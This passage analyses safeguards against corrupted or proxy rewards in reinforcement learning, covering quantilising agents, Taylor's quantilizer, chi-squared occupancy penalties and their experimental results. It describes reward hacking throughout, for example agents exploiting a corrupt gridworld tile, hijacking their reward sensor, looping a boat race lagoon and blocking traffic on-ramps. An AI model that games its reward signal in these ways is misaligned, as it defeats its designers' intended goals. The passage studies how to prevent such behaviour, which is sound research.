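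The bandit learner is worse off in another respect. Ji and colleagues show that it needs to know $A$, at least roughly. An algorithm that is close to optimal for $A$ good arms must have about $\sqrt{A/B}$ times the best achievable regret when there are only $B$ good arms, if $B$ is much smaller than $A$. For instance, an algorithm tuned for 100 good arms would have around ten times the best achievable regret if there were only one. The quantilising agent can instead count its high readings before it chooses, but this adds nothing to its regret bound only because the bound leaves out the reward lost during exploration.

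### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested the quantilising agent on the 25-tile grid where Q-learning had settled on the corrupt tile. Goal tiles are again worth 0.9 and ordinary tiles 0.1, but some versions of the grid have two or four goals instead of one. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and walking into a wall gives a reward of 0.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" compares quantilising agents with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 against $\varepsilon$-greedy Q-learning, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and softmax Q-learning. Each setting was run 100 times for a million steps. With one corrupt tile in 25, the theorem's recommended threshold is 0.8.

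Even with four goals, the grid doesn't meet the assumption behind that recommendation. It is closer to the all-or-nothing profile, so any threshold above 0.1 and up to 0.9 puts the same tiles on the list: the goals and the corrupt tile. With $k$ goals, a uniform draw from that list has an expected true reward of $0.9k/(k+1)$. The table compares this with the average true rewards in the experiment and with the expected true reward of a tile picked at random from the whole grid.

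| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.2$ | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.8$ | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| *Calculated: uniform draw from the list* | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| *Calculated: uniform draw from all tiles* | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

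Adding goals did not help Q-learning and helped softmax only a little, but it helped the quantilising agent a lot. With two and four goals, the quantilising agent's results are close to the values calculated for a uniform draw. An average over 100 runs should have a standard error of about 0.04, and five of the six results are within 0.06 of the calculated value. The sixth is 0.504 instead of 0.60, a little over two standard errors too low, which is unsurprising among six comparisons.

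The variation between runs also fits. A run that ends on a goal averages close to 0.9 and one that ends on the corrupt tile averages close to 0, so the standard deviation should be about 0.42 with two goals and 0.36 with four. The measured values were 0.42 to 0.45 and 0.32 to 0.39, respectively. Q-learning's results hardly varied because it ended on the corrupt tile every time.

With one goal, all three thresholds should have given an average true reward of about 0.45. The lowest threshold gave 0.378, and the highest gave only 0.049, which is worse than picking a tile at random.

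The average observed reward minus the average true reward is the share of time the agents spent on the corrupt tile, because the two rewards differ only there, and by exactly 1. With one goal, this share was 46% for $\delta = 0.2$, 81% for $\delta = 0.5$ and 93% for $\delta = 0.8$, when a uniform draw should give 50% in each case. The share for $\delta = 0.2$ is close enough to 50%, but those agents still earned less than expected because their reward averaged only 0.70 during the rest of their time, as if some runs had ended on an ordinary tile instead of the goal.

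Everitt and colleagues give no explanation for the results with one goal. Chance can't account for them, since the result for $\delta = 0.8$ is about nine standard errors from the calculated value even by the most generous estimate of the spread. The agent as the paper defines it would draw from the same two tiles at every threshold, so the program may have used the threshold differently. But then one would expect a similar trend with two and four goals, and there is none.

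The mismatch occurs with one goal and one corrupt tile, where good tiles no longer outnumber corrupt ones and the general bound guarantees nothing. Even so, a uniform draw would have done much better than the agent did, because the corrupt tile here was a decoy and the goal's observed reward was correct.

The results with two and four goals are only modest evidence for the theory. The environment had one corrupt tile, whose fault never changed, and the agent had a million steps to explore 25 tiles. Under those conditions, the averages mostly confirm that the program drew evenly from its list. The guarantee depends on real environments having more good states than corrupt ones, which these results don't test.

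## Environments where the agent cannot stay in one state

The bounds so far apply when the agent can stay in a good state and collect its reward at every step. A delivery robot can't do this, because after earning a reward for handing over a parcel, it has to travel before it can earn another. Its total reward therefore depends on its whole route. For such environments, Everitt and colleagues define a general quantilising agent that chooses among policies.

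### Why drawing from the best policies fails

The simplest approach, picking at random from all policies with a high average observed reward, gives very little protection if many of those policies get their reward from the same corrupt state.

In the kitchen and shower example with ten actions, one leading to the kitchen and nine to the shower, there are 100 stationary policies. If the robot starts in the kitchen, 10 policies keep it there, 81 move it to the shower and keep it there, and 9 alternate between the two. All of them average at least 0.9 in observed reward, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes none. A policy picked at random has an expected true reward of 0.13 per step and a regret of 0.77, compared with a regret of 0.45 for an agent that picks one of the two states at random.

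### Where a policy's reward comes from

The agent therefore has to keep track of which states each policy's reward comes from. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the long-run share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. The contribution of $s$ to $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{vc}^{\pi}(s) = d_\pi(s)\,\hat R(s) ,$$

which is the part of the policy's average observed reward that it collects in $s$. A set of states $S_i^\delta$ is $\delta$-value supporting for a policy $\pi_i$ if every state in the set contributes at least an equal share of $\delta$:

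$$\mathrm{vc}^{\pi_i}(s) \ge \frac{\delta}{|S_i^\delta|} \quad \text{for every } s \in S_i^\delta .$$

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that cycles through four states forever. The observed reward is 0 in states 1 and 3 and 1 in states 2 and 4. The policy spends a quarter of its time in each state, so states 2 and 4 each contribute 1/4 to its average observed reward. Together they form a value supporting set for $\delta = 1/2$, since each state has to contribute $\delta/2 = 1/4$. State 2 alone would support only $\delta = 1/4$.

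The state that contributes least determines how large $\delta$ can be. If state 4 had an observed reward of 0.2, it would contribute 0.05, and the pair would support only $\delta = 0.1$, although the policy would still average 0.3. The definition is strict because most of that 0.3 would come from state 2 and could be lost to a fault there.

### The general agent and its bound

The general quantilising agent takes a threshold $\delta$ and works as follows:

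1. Estimate the average observed reward of every stationary policy and the contribution of each state to it.
2. Choose a collection of sets that have no states in common, each $\delta$-value supporting for some policy. Among all such collections, choose one that covers as many states as possible. If there is none, report that $\delta$ is too high.
3. Draw one of the covered states, giving each the same probability.
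4. Follow the policy whose set contains that state.

Let $S^\delta$ be the set of all covered states. The agent follows policy $\pi_i$ with probability $|S_i^\delta|/|S^\delta|$, so it favours policies that collect reward in many states. A policy that depends on one state fails completely if that state is corrupt, whereas a policy that depends on twenty fails completely only if all twenty are corrupt. If the agent can stay in any state, each set $S_i^\delta$ can be a single state with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and the agent behaves like the simple agent.

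Theorem 28 bounds its regret. Suppose $q_i$ of the states in $S_i^\delta$ are corrupt and, in the worst case, have a true reward of 0. The other states in the set still contribute at least $\delta/|S_i^\delta|$ each, and there the true reward equals the observed one. The average true reward of $\pi_i$ is therefore at least

$$\left(|S_i^\delta| - q_i\right)\frac{\delta}{|S_i^\delta|} .$$

To get the agent's expected true reward, weight each policy by the probability that the agent follows it:

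$$\sum_i \frac{|S_i^\delta|}{|S^\delta|}\left(|S_i^\delta| - q_i\right)\frac{\delta}{|S_i^\delta|} = \frac{\delta}{|S^\delta|}\sum_i \left(|S_i^\delta| - q_i\right) \ge \delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{|S^\delta|}\right) .$$

The last step works because the sets don't overlap, so each corrupt state counts only once. No policy can earn more than 1 per step, which gives

$$\text{time-averaged regret} \le 1 - \delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{|S^\delta|}\right) .$$

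This bound has the same form as the first inequality for the simple agent. It contains the number of states the agent found, so it needs no assumption about how common high-reward states are, and an agent that knows $q$ can again choose the best $\delta$.

### Why the bound is usually weak

$\delta$ can't exceed a policy's average observed reward, because the policy's supporting set alone contributes at least $\delta$ to that average. If a robot makes a delivery once every twenty steps and earns nothing in between, $\delta$ is at most 0.05, and the bound is at least 0.95 even if no sensor is faulty.

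Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the bound still keeps regret away from 1, which they call a significant improvement on the two Bayesian agents. The comparison is less favourable than it sounds, because those agents had a regret close to 1 in environments where some policy could earn 1 per step. If the best delivery route earns 0.05 per step, no agent can have a regret above 0.05.

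Suppose the robot has 50 separate loops of ten states each. At the end of a lap, it can repeat the loop or start any other. In each loop, two states have an observed reward of 1 and the rest have 0, and at most five states are corrupt. A rewarding state contributes 0.1 to the policy of repeating its loop, so each pair supports $\delta = 0.2$. The 50 pairs cover 100 states, and the theorem gives

$$1 - 0.2\left(1 - \frac{5}{100}\right) = 0.81 .$$

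If faulty sensors can only read too high, no policy can earn more than 0.2 per step. The agent's expected true reward is at least 0.19, so its regret is at most 0.01. Almost all of the theorem's regret bound of 0.81 comes from comparing the agent with a reward of 1, which no policy can reach. A robot that always picks the same loop could lose the full 0.2, because both of that loop's rewarding states might be corrupt. The general agent reduces this worst-case loss by a factor of twenty, which the theorem's bound does not show.

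The remedy is to replace the 1 in the bound with the highest average true reward that any policy could have. If the observed reward is never lower than the true reward, this value is at most the highest average observed reward, which the agent knows from its first step.

If sensors can also read too low, as the definition of a CRMDP allows, the loss can be much larger. Five states with an observed reward of 0 might all have a true reward of 1 and lie in the same loop. The optimal policy then earns 0.7 per step, while the general agent averages 0.21, so the agent's regret is 0.49. No agent can do better in the worst case, because every agent has at least one loop where it spends at most a fiftieth of its time, and the hidden rewards could be in that loop. So whether designers can rule out readings that are too low matters far more here than the exact number of faults.

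### The unichain condition

Everitt and colleagues state Theorem 28 for unichain environments, in which every stationary policy has a long-run distribution over states that doesn't depend on the starting state. Researchers studying average reward often assume this because it ensures a unique limiting distribution, as *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. The condition is strong, but the 2017 paper's summary table omits it and lists the weak bound under limited corruption with "no other assumptions".

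An environment is not unichain if two of its states have actions that let the agent stay there, because a policy that stays in both will remain in whichever one it reaches first. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (Atia, Beckus and colleagues, 2020) gives a three-state example in which adding a single stay action violates the condition. The easy-environment assumption puts a stay action in every state, so no easy environment with more than one state is unichain. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover the simple case it is supposed to generalise.

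Removing the stay actions often doesn't help. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback*, note that an environment without random transitions is unichain only if any two of its loops share a state. The gridworld would not be unichain even without its stay action, because an agent could move back and forth between two tiles in one corner or two in another. The 50 separate delivery loops aren't unichain either. They would be if every loop ran through the same depot and the robot chose its next route there, but the bound would still be 0.81, since each loop would keep its two rewarding states.

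The proof requires much less than the unichain condition, because it uses the long-run distribution only to calculate how often a sampled policy visits its supporting states. Atia and colleagues explain that the long-run share of time in each state always exists when the number of states is finite. In the four-state loop, for example, the probability of being in state 1 at a given step never converges, but the share of time spent there does. *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (2025) averages over time for the same reason.

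A policy can have several groups of states that it never leaves once it enters them, but within each group the shares don't depend on the starting state. The proof can be repaired by pairing each policy with one such group, measuring the contributions there, and having the agent travel to that group before it follows the policy. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the repaired proof covers the separate loops, the gridworld and every easy environment.

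Arora and colleagues point out that every unichain environment is also weakly communicating, which means that, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good, the agent can get from any state to any other. Without this property, exploration could trap the agent in poor states, so the repaired theorem has to assume it separately. This weaker condition is still better to rely on than the unichain condition, because standard graph algorithms can check it quickly. Tsitsiklis (2007), in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs*, proved that deciding whether an environment violates the unichain condition is NP-complete in general, so no efficient method is known.

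### Spreading visits over time

Where the unichain condition does hold, the agent doesn't need to commit to one draw. Imagine a mixture that spends a share $|S_i^\delta|/|S^\delta|$ of its time on each policy $\pi_i$. A state in $S_i^\delta$ then contributes at least

$$\frac{|S_i^\delta|}{|S^\delta|}\cdot\frac{\delta}{|S_i^\delta|} = \frac{\delta}{|S^\delta|} ,$$

so the whole of $S^\delta$ is a value-supporting set for the mixture, with the same $\delta$. Atia and colleagues describe a one-to-one correspondence in unichain environments between stationary policies, including randomised ones, and the solutions of a linear programme for long-run frequencies. It follows that a single stationary policy can produce the mixture, and the bound applies to it directly.

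For the robot with a depot, this policy picks a new route at random after every lap and averages at least 0.19 in the long run. A robot that picks one route at random and keeps to it has the same expected reward, but if two of the 50 routes have faults in both of their rewarding states, it has a 4% chance of never getting any reward. With separate loops, the robot can get the same benefit by running all 50 in turn.

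### The boat and the hijacked sensor

Everitt and colleagues speculate that a quantilising agent in their boat race example would need to give up only about 20% of its observed reward, roughly the lagoon's advantage, to choose from a large range of winning policies.

Under the paper's definition, however, having many winning policies makes little difference if they all hit the same targets. Suppose a racing policy hits 30 targets and the lagoon policy hits three others repeatedly. If each target is one state, the agent races with probability 30/33, or 91%. But if the state includes the time elapsed, each hit happens in a different state. The lagoon policy scores 36 hits in the time the racing policy takes to hit 30 targets, so the probability of racing falls to 30/66, or 45%.

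The other example is an agent that hijacks its own reward channel. The paper suggests that a quantilising agent may be less likely to do this, because overriding a sensor may take such a deliberate sequence of actions that few policies manage it. But the general agent draws from states, not policies, so the rarity of these policies makes no difference. Suppose a hijacked sensor reads 1 everywhere. The state then has to record whether the hijacking has happened, so every room in a house has a second, corrupt version with an observed reward of 1. If the robot can stay in any room, all the corrupt versions qualify at every threshold, and the agent draws one of them at least half of the time.

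### Computation and open extensions

The general agent is a theoretical device that Everitt and colleagues call unsuitable for practical use. Even the small gridworld has $5^{25}$ (about $3 \times 10^{17}$) stationary policies, not counting randomised ones. Testing them all at a million per second would take more than nine thousand years. The agent would then have to find the best collection of non-overlapping sets, which is also a hard combinatorial problem.

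The agent can avoid trying every policy by learning what each of the five actions does on each of the 25 tiles, which is 125 combinations, and calculating the long-run shares from those. If it looks for one mixed policy, it can also use a linear programme to check whether any policy supports a given set of states. It still has to choose the set, and 25 states have about 34 million subsets. Searching them all is feasible for a toy grid, but a realistic environment would require some approximation.

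The paper also leaves open how to handle infinitely many states. The agent couldn't visit them all or draw one uniformly, and another measure of how much of the environment is corrupt would have to replace the ratio $q/|S^\delta|$. If the state is hidden, the agent can't be sure that two policies get their reward from different states. A corrupt signal about the state could be worse, since it might make one corrupt state look like many.

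Corruption that changes over time makes the first step unreliable, because contributions measured during exploration may no longer hold when the agent follows its chosen policy. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) later studied agents that tamper with their own rewards, using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how an agent's decisions affect its rewards.

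## Guarantees relative to a trusted policy

The number of corrupt states is an unreliable measure of risk because it depends on how the designers describe the environment. They can instead weight each state by how often a trusted base policy visits it. This policy might come from a record of people doing the same task. If people spend 0.1% of their time in the shower, the shower has a weight of 0.1%, however many states it consists of. Hijacking the reward sensor creates corrupt copies of the rooms, but these have zero weight if nobody ever hijacks it.

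### Taylor's quantilizer

Everitt and colleagues adapted their agent from Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which starts from a base distribution $\gamma$ over actions, such as the probability that a person would choose each one. An action can be a whole plan. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected observed reward and draws one from the top share $\alpha$ of the distribution. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. It imitates people when $\alpha = 1$ and, as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, approaches an agent that always takes the highest-ranked action a person might take.

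Suppose each action $a$ has a hidden cost $c(a) \ge 0$, the amount by which its true reward falls short of its observed reward. The quantilizer picks no action more than $1/\alpha$ times as often as the base distribution does. If $Q(a)$ is the probability that it picks $a$, then $Q(a) \le \gamma(a)/\alpha$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c] .$$

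Drawing from the top 10% multiplies the expected hidden cost by at most 10, and drawing from the top 1% by at most 100. This holds for every cost function, so the designers only need to believe that people doing the task rarely cause much hidden harm, even if they don't know what might go wrong. The state-counting bound is the special case where the base distribution weights every state equally.

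No other rule can offer the same protection and a higher observed reward. If a rule picks some action more than $1/\alpha$ times as often as people do, the hidden cost might all lie in that action, and the multiplier would then exceed $1/\alpha$. To stay within the limit for every cost function, a rule must therefore cap the probability of each action at $\gamma(a)/\alpha$. The quantilizer gets the most observed reward under that cap because it gives actions their maximum probability in order of observed reward, starting with the highest, until the probabilities sum to one.

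The best value of $\alpha$ depends on how much hidden cost the base distribution already has. Let $k$ be its expected hidden cost, and suppose observed rewards range evenly from 0 to 1 under the base distribution. The top share $\alpha$ then averages $1 - \alpha/2$ in observed reward, so the expected true reward is at least

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2} - \frac{k}{\alpha} .$$

This lower bound is highest at $\alpha = \sqrt{2k}$, where it equals $1 - \sqrt{2k}$. If $k = 0.001$, the quantilizer should draw from the top 4.5%, and its expected true reward is at least 0.955, compared with 0.499 for imitation. The shortfall of $\sqrt{2k}$ has the same form as the best possible regret when counting states, with $k$ in place of the corrupt share.

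### When quantilising is the right rule

The derivation assumed that hidden costs are never negative, so true reward can be lower than observed reward $\hat U$ but not higher. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) analyzes the case without this assumption. In Carey's setting, the demonstrations' average true reward is at most $k$ below their average observed reward, and the only other information about the errors is a limit in one direction or the other.

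| Limit on the errors | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| True reward is at most $c$ above observed reward | Quantilise | $\mathbb{E}_Q[\hat U] - \dfrac{k}{\alpha} - \dfrac{(1-\alpha)\,c}{\alpha}$ |
| True reward is at most $c$ below observed reward | Maximise observed reward, or imitate | The larger of $\max \hat U - c$ and $\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\hat U] - k$ |
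| None | Imitate exactly | $\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\hat U] - k$ |

In the first row, setting $c = 0$ gives Taylor's bound. A positive $c$ loosens the bound surprisingly fast. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the last term is $9c$, because hidden gains and losses can cancel in the demonstrations but not in the part that the quantilizer keeps. For example, if the top tenth of actions each had a hidden loss of 0.9 and the rest each had a hidden gain of 0.1, people would lose nothing on average, but the quantilizer would lose 0.9. MIRI mentions a related weakness, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

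In the second row, the loss from maximising can't exceed $c$, so there is no reason to maximise only partially. Carey's theorem gives the limit as the smaller of the two guarantees, which can't be right because each rule achieves its own guarantee. The proof supports the larger guarantee as the limit, and the conclusion about which rule to use still holds.

In the third row, an agent that departs at all from the demonstrations can have an arbitrarily large expected loss. Such an agent takes some action more often than people do and another less often. The first action could have a huge hidden loss that a hidden gain from the second cancels in the demonstrations, but not fully in the agent's behaviour. Losses are limited in a CRMDP, because all rewards are between 0 and 1, but designers who want to quantilise should still check whether their reward signal could be too low as well as too high.

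Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately poor rewards:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley quickly, but its observed reward was its position to the right. The demonstrations were 901 runs.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, but its observed reward was how far it leaned forward. There were 3,835 demonstrations.
- In Video Pinball, the observed reward was the game score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. There were 380 demonstrations.

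Reinforcement learning agents that maximised observed reward did badly on all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them on each one. In Hopper, a quantilizer with $\alpha = 0.01$ did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger $\alpha$ did not. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

Video Pinball was the only task of the three where the theory gave quantilizers a guarantee, since the penalty can only lower the true reward. A lack of data may have been part of the trouble, because the agents were neural networks trained to copy the best demonstrations, and the top 1% of 380 games is about four games. The theorems assume that the agent can sample exactly from the base distribution, and these experiments suggest that this assumption matters in practice.

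### Quantilising a long task

MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a robot makes ten decisions and quantilizes each one separately with $\alpha = 0.1$, it may carry out some sequences of actions $10^{10}$ times as often as a person would. If one of those sequences has the hidden cost, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Quantilizing whole sequences instead would restore the factor of 10, but the robot would then gain much less observed reward.

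In *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, Kosoy (2018) uses the structure of an MDP to avoid this choice. The hidden cost is now a sum of penalties, one for each visit to a state. As before, $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, except that later steps now count for less, and $d_0(s)$ is the same share for the base policy. If the base policy's average penalty is at most $k$, the worst case is that the whole penalty falls on the state whose share of time has grown by the largest factor. The guaranteed true reward is therefore

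$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\hat R(s) \;-\; k\,\max_s \frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_0(s)} .$$

The largest ratio plays the part of $1/\alpha$, and the policy must avoid states that the base policy never visits.

Kosoy uses a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve in polynomial time, to find the policy that maximises this guarantee. The unknowns are the guaranteed value $v$ and the share of time spent on each action in each state. One set of constraints ensures that some policy can produce those shares. Another requires $v$ to be at most the average observed reward minus $k\,d_\pi(s)/d_0(s)$ for every state $s$ that the base policy visits. The resulting policy chooses actions in each state in proportion to their shares.

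Kosoy's method has only 126 unknowns in the 25-tile gridworld with five actions, whereas the general agent of Everitt and colleagues would have to test every stationary policy. But Kosoy's method requires the transition probabilities and how the base policy divides its time, so an agent would have to learn these first.

The assumption that penalties add up state by state is also restrictive. One dripping tap does no harm, but a robot that leaves a tap dripping in every room may flood the house. The designers can handle this by including the number of dripping taps in the state. A state with ten dripping taps then has almost no weight under the base policy, so the robot has to avoid it. If the designers leave the number out, the guarantee doesn't cover the flood.

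### Observed reward that correlates with true reward

Both approaches so far use the average error under the base policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead use the correlation between observed and true reward. One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few automated cars help regulate traffic flow. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the observed reward is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when an agent maximises average speed, its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

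An observed reward is $r$-correlated if its correlation with true reward is $r > 0$ when each state-action pair is weighted by how often it occurs under the base policy (the occupancy measure $d_0(s,a)$). The errors can be arbitrarily large for pairs that the base policy never reaches. The definition also excludes the reversed reward $1 - \dot R$ from the No Free Lunch proof, because replacing $\dot R$ by $1 - \dot R$ changes the correlation from $r$ to $-r$.

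Let $\dot J(\pi)$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ be a policy's average true and observed reward, with later steps again counting for less, and let $\dot\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy $\pi_0$. Theorem 5.1 in the paper is

$$\frac{\dot J(\pi) - \dot J(\pi_0)}{\dot\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_0)}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\;\chi^2(d_\pi \,\|\, d_0)}\right) .$$

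The left side is the gain in true reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. The first term on the right is the gain in observed reward, also in standard deviations. The square root is a penalty for departing from the base policy. It disappears if $r = 1$, and otherwise it grows with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(d_\pi \,\|\, d_0) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\bigl(d_\pi(s,a) - d_0(s,a)\bigr)^2}{d_0(s,a)} ,$$

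which is zero if the two policies visit everything equally often. The theorem applies only to policies that stay within what the base policy sometimes does.

The proof is short. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and call them $\dot Z$ and $\hat Z$. The error $E = \hat Z - r\dot Z$ then has mean 0 and variance $1 - r^2$ under the base policy. The new policy's average error is $\sum (d_\pi - d_0)\,E$, since subtracting the base policy's average changes nothing. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

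$$\sum_{s,a} (d_\pi - d_0)\,E \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_{s,a} d_0\,E^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,a} \frac{(d_\pi - d_0)^2}{d_0}} = \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(d_\pi \,\|\, d_0)} .$$

The gain in observed reward is $r$ times the gain in true reward plus this average error, and rearranging gives the theorem.

### Why the penalty takes this form

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually penalise a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. It can be small even when the new policy makes a rare disaster much more common. Suppose the base policy reaches a certain state once in a million steps, and a new policy spends 1% of its time there but otherwise behaves the same. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, compared with 2.3 for drawing from the top tenth of the base distribution, so the first policy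 looks much safer by this measure.

Chi-squared divergence reverses the order: it is about 100 for the first policy and 9 for the second. If $r = 0.9$, the correlation allows an error of up to 436 standard deviations in a state that rare, which would lower the first policy's average true reward by 4.4 standard deviations. An error of that size is possible if rewards vary little during ordinary behaviour and the rare state is catastrophic by comparison.

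Developers also usually compare the two policies' actions rather than the states they visit, and small differences in actions can add up over a long task. Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance per step of wandering into a room with a broken sensor, where it then stays. If a new policy raises that chance to 0.2%, the robot's actions are almost the same at every step, but over a horizon of about a thousand steps, the share of time it spends in the room rises from a half to two-thirds. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty on differences in actions, there is an environment in which a policy improves on the penalised objective but has a lower true reward than the base policy.

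The two kinds of comparison are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response to each prompt, because the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. They differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

### How much improvement the theorem guarantees

Theorem 5.1 also applies to quantilizers. Drawing from the top share $\alpha$ multiplies the base probability by $1/\alpha$ for the actions in that share and by 0 for the others, so

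$$\chi^2 = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^2 - 1 = \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1 .$$

If observed reward is normally distributed under the base policy, the average of the top share, and hence the guarantee, is easy to calculate. The table covers a one-step problem, where the agent can choose its probabilities freely. Gains are in standard deviations, and "none" means that true reward may fall below the base policy's.

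| Top share $\alpha$ | Gain in observed reward | Guaranteed true gain, $r = 0.99$ | Guaranteed true gain, $r = 0.9$ | Guaranteed true gain, $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.40 | none |
| 20% | 1.40 | 1.13 | 0.59 | none |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.35 | 0.50 | none |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.27 | none | none |

A correlation of 0.9 guarantees an expected true gain of only 0.50 standard deviations for the top tenth, and nothing for the top hundredth. If both rewards followed a joint normal distribution, the expected true gain from the top tenth would be 1.58 for $r = 0.9$ and 0.88 for $r = 0.5$. The guarantee is much lower because it must hold even when errors cluster among the actions with the highest observed reward, as they do in the boat race and the shower.

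Other rules can do better than a quantilizer under this assumption. For example, an agent could weight each action by how far its observed reward is above a cutoff one standard deviation below the mean, and ignore actions below the cutoff. This rule has a chi-squared divergence of only 0.64 and guarantees a gain of 0.17 when $r = 0.5$, while no quantilizer guarantees any gain. Under Taylor's assumption, which limits the average hidden cost, the agent needs to control the largest ratio between new and old probabilities. A correlation instead limits the average *squared* error, which favours a gradual preference over a sharp cutoff.

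Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case exactly. They consider every true reward function that has correlation $r$ with the observed reward, and train the agent against the one that is worst for its current policy. If $g$ is the gain in observed reward in standard deviations, the guaranteed gain in true reward becomes

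$$r\,g - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(d_\pi \,\|\, d_0) - g^2} .$$

For the top tenth with $r = 0.9$, this raises the guarantee from 0.50 to 0.52, and for the gradual preference with $r = 0.5$, from 0.17 to 0.22. Both formulas are positive exactly when $g^2$ exceeds $(1-r^2)\chi^2$, so every "none" in the table stays "none". With $r = 0.5$, drawing from the top tenth could leave the agent 1.23 standard deviations worse off than the base policy.

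Liu and colleagues report that their method achieved better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw's in five environments, and that its results varied less when the correlation changed. Another version of the method, for true rewards that are a weighted sum of known features such as speed and commuting time, lets designers see which features a policy is most vulnerable to.

All of these guarantees require a value for $r$, which the agent can't work out from observed reward alone. The designers have to assess true reward by a more careful method on a sample of the base policy's behaviour. This is easier than assessing everything an agent might do.

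### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on the traffic simulation and four other tasks. In the pandemic task, an agent sets lockdown rules, and the observed reward leaves out their political downsides. In the glucose task, the agent gives insulin to simulated patients with diabetes, and the observed reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin. The language model task uses a small reward model for observed reward and a larger one for true reward. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant appear watered.

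The table gives median true rewards over five runs. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands. "Occupancy penalty" means a chi-squared penalty on states and actions, and "usual penalty" means a KL penalty on actions alone.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Usual penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
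| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the base policy in all five environments, and in the traffic simulation its true reward was 25 times as negative. With the occupancy penalty, it did better than the base policy in every environment. The usual penalty worked nearly as well for traffic and the language model, but made almost no difference in the pandemic task and slightly worsened the result in the glucose task.

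These figures are for the best penalty strength the researchers tried, and they needed true reward to identify it. Designers who can't measure true reward would have to rely on the theorem's recommended strength, $\hat\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, and might do less well. But Laidlaw and colleagues found that the occupancy penalty worked over a wider range of strengths than the action penalty, so a poor choice of strength does less harm.

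### Better than the base policy, but not necessarily good

Theorem 5.1 guarantees an improvement over the base policy, which is weaker than low regret against the best policy. The two are related by simple subtraction:

$$\text{regret of the agent} \;\le\; \text{regret of the base policy} - \text{guaranteed gain} .$$

The agent is nearly optimal if the base policy is, but it may be only slightly better than a poor base policy. In the pandemic task, training on true reward reached −2.65, so the base policy's regret was at least 9.6. With the occupancy penalty, the agent's regret was still at least about 8.5.

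The best policy may also depend on something the base policy never does, in which case the theorem can't apply to it. Even a better policy that stays within the base policy's range may have no positive guarantee. For any $r$ below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where some policy improves both observed and true reward but no policy has a positive guarantee. An agent that maximises the guarantee would then stay with the base policy, which is safe but brings no improvement.

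### Picking the best of many responses

A language model's own distribution of responses is a natural base policy. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses to a prompt from the model and keeps the one with the highest score from a reward model. No response becomes more than $n$ times as likely as under the base policy, so the method resembles a quantilizer with $\alpha = 1/n$.
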